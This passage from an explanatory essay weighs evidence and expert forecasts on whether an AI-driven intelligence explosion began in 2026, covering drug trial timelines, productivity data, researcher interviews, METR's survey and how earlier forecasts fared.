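Some effects of AI would take years to appear even if everyone adopted it immediately. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Before approving a drug, regulators usually require a Phase 3 trial, which tests whether the drug works and is safe in a large group of patients. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well.

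Most of that time has little to do with intelligence. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs get worse. AI might find suitable patients sooner or choose drugs that are less likely to fail, but doctors would still have to follow patients through a year of treatment.

Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. AI that finished the laboratory work overnight would cut the total from ten years to six, and a thousand copies of it would not make that drug arrive any earlier. But those copies could send many more drugs into trials at the same time, so approvals might surge in the 2030s. Rentosertib is weak evidence about the AI of 2026, because it had to go through earlier trials and so came from much older systems.

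Mathematics doesn't have this delay. A proof can go from first idea to machine-checked result within days, and the AI results of 2026, including OpenAI's progress on 372 problems at once, have moved the field well away from its earlier trend. Mathematics is the field that most clearly passes the transformation test so far, and it is also the one where physical experiments, customers and regulators matter least.

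### What quiet data can show

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the world are what count, and that they come slowly. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws adapt. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, the ordinary productivity figures of 2026 are to be expected, and a surge in benchmark scores gives little reason to change the forecast.

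People who take an intelligence explosion seriously can accept much of this and still reply that the figures come from the wrong place, because an explosion driven by software would begin inside a few laboratories. The usual obstacles to adopting AI are weak there, since the staff understand the technology, need no regulator's permission to use it on their own code and have a strong motive to try. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that AI leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, while the share of all US work hours that involved AI rose by less than two percentage points over a similar period. The two measures are not the same, but the contrast fits the argument.

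Even very powerful AI might have little visible effect on economic growth if employers adopt it slowly. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that computer-based work accounts for a third of the economy and that AI capable of doubling its output becomes available tomorrow. If every employer adopted it within two years, annual economic growth would rise by roughly 10 percentage points, even if computer work could not easily replace other kinds. If only a tenth of that work changed in that time, growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. Productivity would then grow by less than 4% a year, not far above the 3.2% that the United States recorded in 2024.

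Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong as a forecast about the economy but weaker as evidence about what is happening inside AI laboratories. The opposing argument needs a date by which effects should appear in the data. Without one, anyone can explain away data that show no acceleration by pointing to secret models and asking for more time.

### Predictions for the end of 2028

AI could improve explosively and still spread slowly, so we can tell the two views apart only if each side makes predictions in advance. The predictions below follow from the arguments, but the numbers are proposals neither side has endorsed.

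| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If an explosion has begun in the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of the best models, including unreleased ones | Steady, or a burst that fades | Clearly faster in 2028 than in 2027, and faster in 2027 than in 2026 |
| US productivity growth | 1.5% to 3.5% a year | The same in 2027, then above 3.5% unless companies withhold their best models |
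| Employment in computer-based jobs | Weak hiring of beginners, little change for experienced staff | Falling demand for experienced staff too, soon after capable models go on sale |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth slows as the easiest customers sign up | Growth speeds up with each major release |
| Science | Large gains in mathematics and software, modest ones elsewhere | Gains spread quickly to every field where a computer can check the answer |
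| New drugs reaching patients | No surge | No surge |

Drug approvals can't distinguish between the views by 2028, and productivity can do so only if companies release their strongest models. The best test is the progress of unreleased models, but outsiders can measure it only with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Without that access, jobs and science are the next best indicators, because they could change before national output does.

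The growth models suggest how long to wait. If fully automated research had begun in October 2026 and sped up as in the worked example, research would be ten times as fast by March 2028. If the laboratories release their models as usual and every row of the table still looks normal at the end of 2028, the most natural conclusion would be that no such explosion had begun in 2026. A slower explosion, with people still doing part of the research, could take longer to show.

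## Expert surveys and forecasts

People who must decide before the data are conclusive can ask experts what they expect. AI researchers know what building a model involves, and professional forecasters have track records that others can check.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The researchers found participants through published papers, conference workshops and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

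Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI masters coding first and research later. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 saw technical limits that might prevent explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The experiments of 2026 have so far supported that expectation.

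Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often thought automation would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change.

The two groups also explained the gap differently. A researcher who had left one of the companies said people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants added that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, some company researchers may have held their views before they saw internal data.

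Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed. People who find the subject silly were probably less likely to accept, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The interviewers also combined two of the six tests by describing an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. A participant who doubted this would happen might still have expected a huge speed-up with people in charge.

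The interviewers also asked what would change participants' minds. One PhD student said theirs would change if AI invented a new post-training method and showed that it worked on a fairly large model. Epoch AI set a similar task in 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both fell well short.

### METR's forecasting pilot

Also in August 2025, METR (2025) published a small survey of probability estimates. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

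METR's main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines hardware and software. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so an explosion that started in mid-2028 would probably come too late to count.

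| Situation | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 20% | 8% |
| Tests show AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row shows that the two groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could do long research projects. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, partly because many already expected that to happen by 2027. The failures in the 2026 shadow evaluations are therefore more relevant to their forecasts than high scores on short tasks.

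The experts and superforecasters did not come closer on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap.

With so few participants, one or two different answers could move a median noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Its later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not resolve the question either, because it covers one company over about one year and uses a different baseline.

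### Opinion in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many prominent forecasts had become much shorter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out his own in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, he interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo's group had just published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's forecast in October, and Digg reported one by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in November.

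| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather lose all its human ones | Likely in 2027 |
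| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, even though their forecasts sound far apart. AI might reach a minimal form of general intelligence in 2027, set off no intelligence explosion before 2029, and take until 2040 to automate everything.

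Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree, giving the same event probabilities of 20% and 50% respectively. Erdil doubts whether better AI can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips for long enough to produce, for example, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Even so, the gap between their estimates is smaller than it looks. By Bayes' rule, evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

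Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that AI will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. Lambert thinks this is why top researchers at AI companies expect it to soon be better than them at their jobs. But Lambert expects faster engineering to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different.

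### Who changed their minds

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The METR report and the companies' own figures helped change his mind, but he writes most about mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving, in 2026, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field.

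Patel argues that AI research should be even easier to automate usefully than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, not just answers to questions, whereas an AI company can use any recipe that improves its models, even if no one understands why it works. This is a good reply to people who say that AI lacks deep ideas. But checking a recipe takes more chips and time than checking a finished proof by computer. And Epoch AI's agents had the kind of goal Patel describes, to raise a score by any legitimate method, but still fell short.

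The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of the METR report. Eli Lifland now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 rather than around 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

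When something so unlikely seems to have happened, either the model was wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly assumed the model was wrong. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in these, superhuman AI researchers arrived around February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the group couldn't explain why its model had failed, which is a reason to be careful with its next prediction. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and a forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should take that lower figure seriously.

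Zvi puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described what was happening.

Erdil may have changed his forecast too. An earlier interview with Patel has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would put AGI well after 2040, although AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone.

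### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. In its scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and then AI research, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group has since stressed that 2027 was the single most likely year, not the median. If the possible dates stretch far into the future, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening.

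In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised this to about 75% in a July update to the same post. The group was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% in February.

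The scenario's most relevant forecast here is that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February the group judged progress to be behind this forecast, but in November it judged progress to be five months ahead. The November figure of 1.7 covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more compute, so it isn't directly comparable with 1.9. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, it would have to advance 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

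Events are still behind the scenario by another measure, the length of the tasks AI can reliably do inside OpenAI. Naam finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's defence that it had come true at Anthropic, though not everywhere, but judges the prediction wrong anyway. Anthropic's published figures first put Claude's share above 90% in September 2026, so even inside the company the prediction may have been about a year late.

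In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that whatever they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The table lists some of the forecasting errors he found.

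| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, on solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 | 2026 |
| Most forecasters, on METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
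| Todd, on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August, four were too optimistic, including Amodei's and Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated. Two of the misses were the predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. So forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores and revenue, while some prominent people expected AI to change work sooner than it did. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

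None of these results shows who is good at predicting an intelligence explosion. A person could forecast benchmark scores well by extending past scores in a straight line, but the dispute is about whether progress will depart from that trend.

### How much weight to give experts

People inside the companies know things that others don't, and Todd's comparison is a reason to take them seriously. But outsiders often can't check insiders' forecasts because they don't know the evidence behind them. In an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee claimed to have inside information but wouldn't say whether it was a new model or a test result. Most employees also have a financial interest in their company's success.

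People with inside access to the laboratories also disagree. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, yet is one of the more cautious forecasters. The speed-up may also differ between laboratories, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, shortly before METR found a large one at Anthropic.

The more alarmed forecasters share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Patel, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues all rely heavily on METR's report. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers. Lifland and colleagues use several methods, but these aren't independent either, because many of them rely on capability scores, automation ratings and staff estimates that all come from Anthropic.

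Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ (rho), their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2, so the other nine add very little. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is probably high. If METR's estimate turned out to be wrong, most of these forecasts would have to change together.

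Forecasts have also changed direction. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its forecasters moved their expected dates later over the rest of that year, then returned to 2027 in November 2026. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but these reversals suggest that the exact dates depend heavily on the latest data.

### Forecasts mistaken for reports

Commentators often confuse the claim that an intelligence explosion is coming with the claim that one has begun, though the two need different evidence. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, wrote that Patel thinks AI will soon be doing the research behind its successors and that "the process has already begun". Patel does say in his essay that AI is speeding up research now, but he expects AI that matches the best human researchers to be possibly a few months away and possibly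 a couple of years.

Leighton Woodhouse made a similar leap after METR's report, arguing in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns a dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which could happen while people still direct the research.

Some definitions of "begun" include a forecast. Zvi accepts that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time, but says it has clearly begun in earnest when people are increasingly out of the loop and progress is accelerating in a way that should continue for what would once have been many years' worth of advances. Nobody could confirm from today's records alone that the acceleration will continue that long.

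Many of the boldest forecasts count against the claim that an explosion is already under way. Responding to METR's report in November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027", so citing him as an authority for the claim that it began in 2026 misreads him. Someone could also accept everything METR found at Anthropic and still, like Erdil, put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%.
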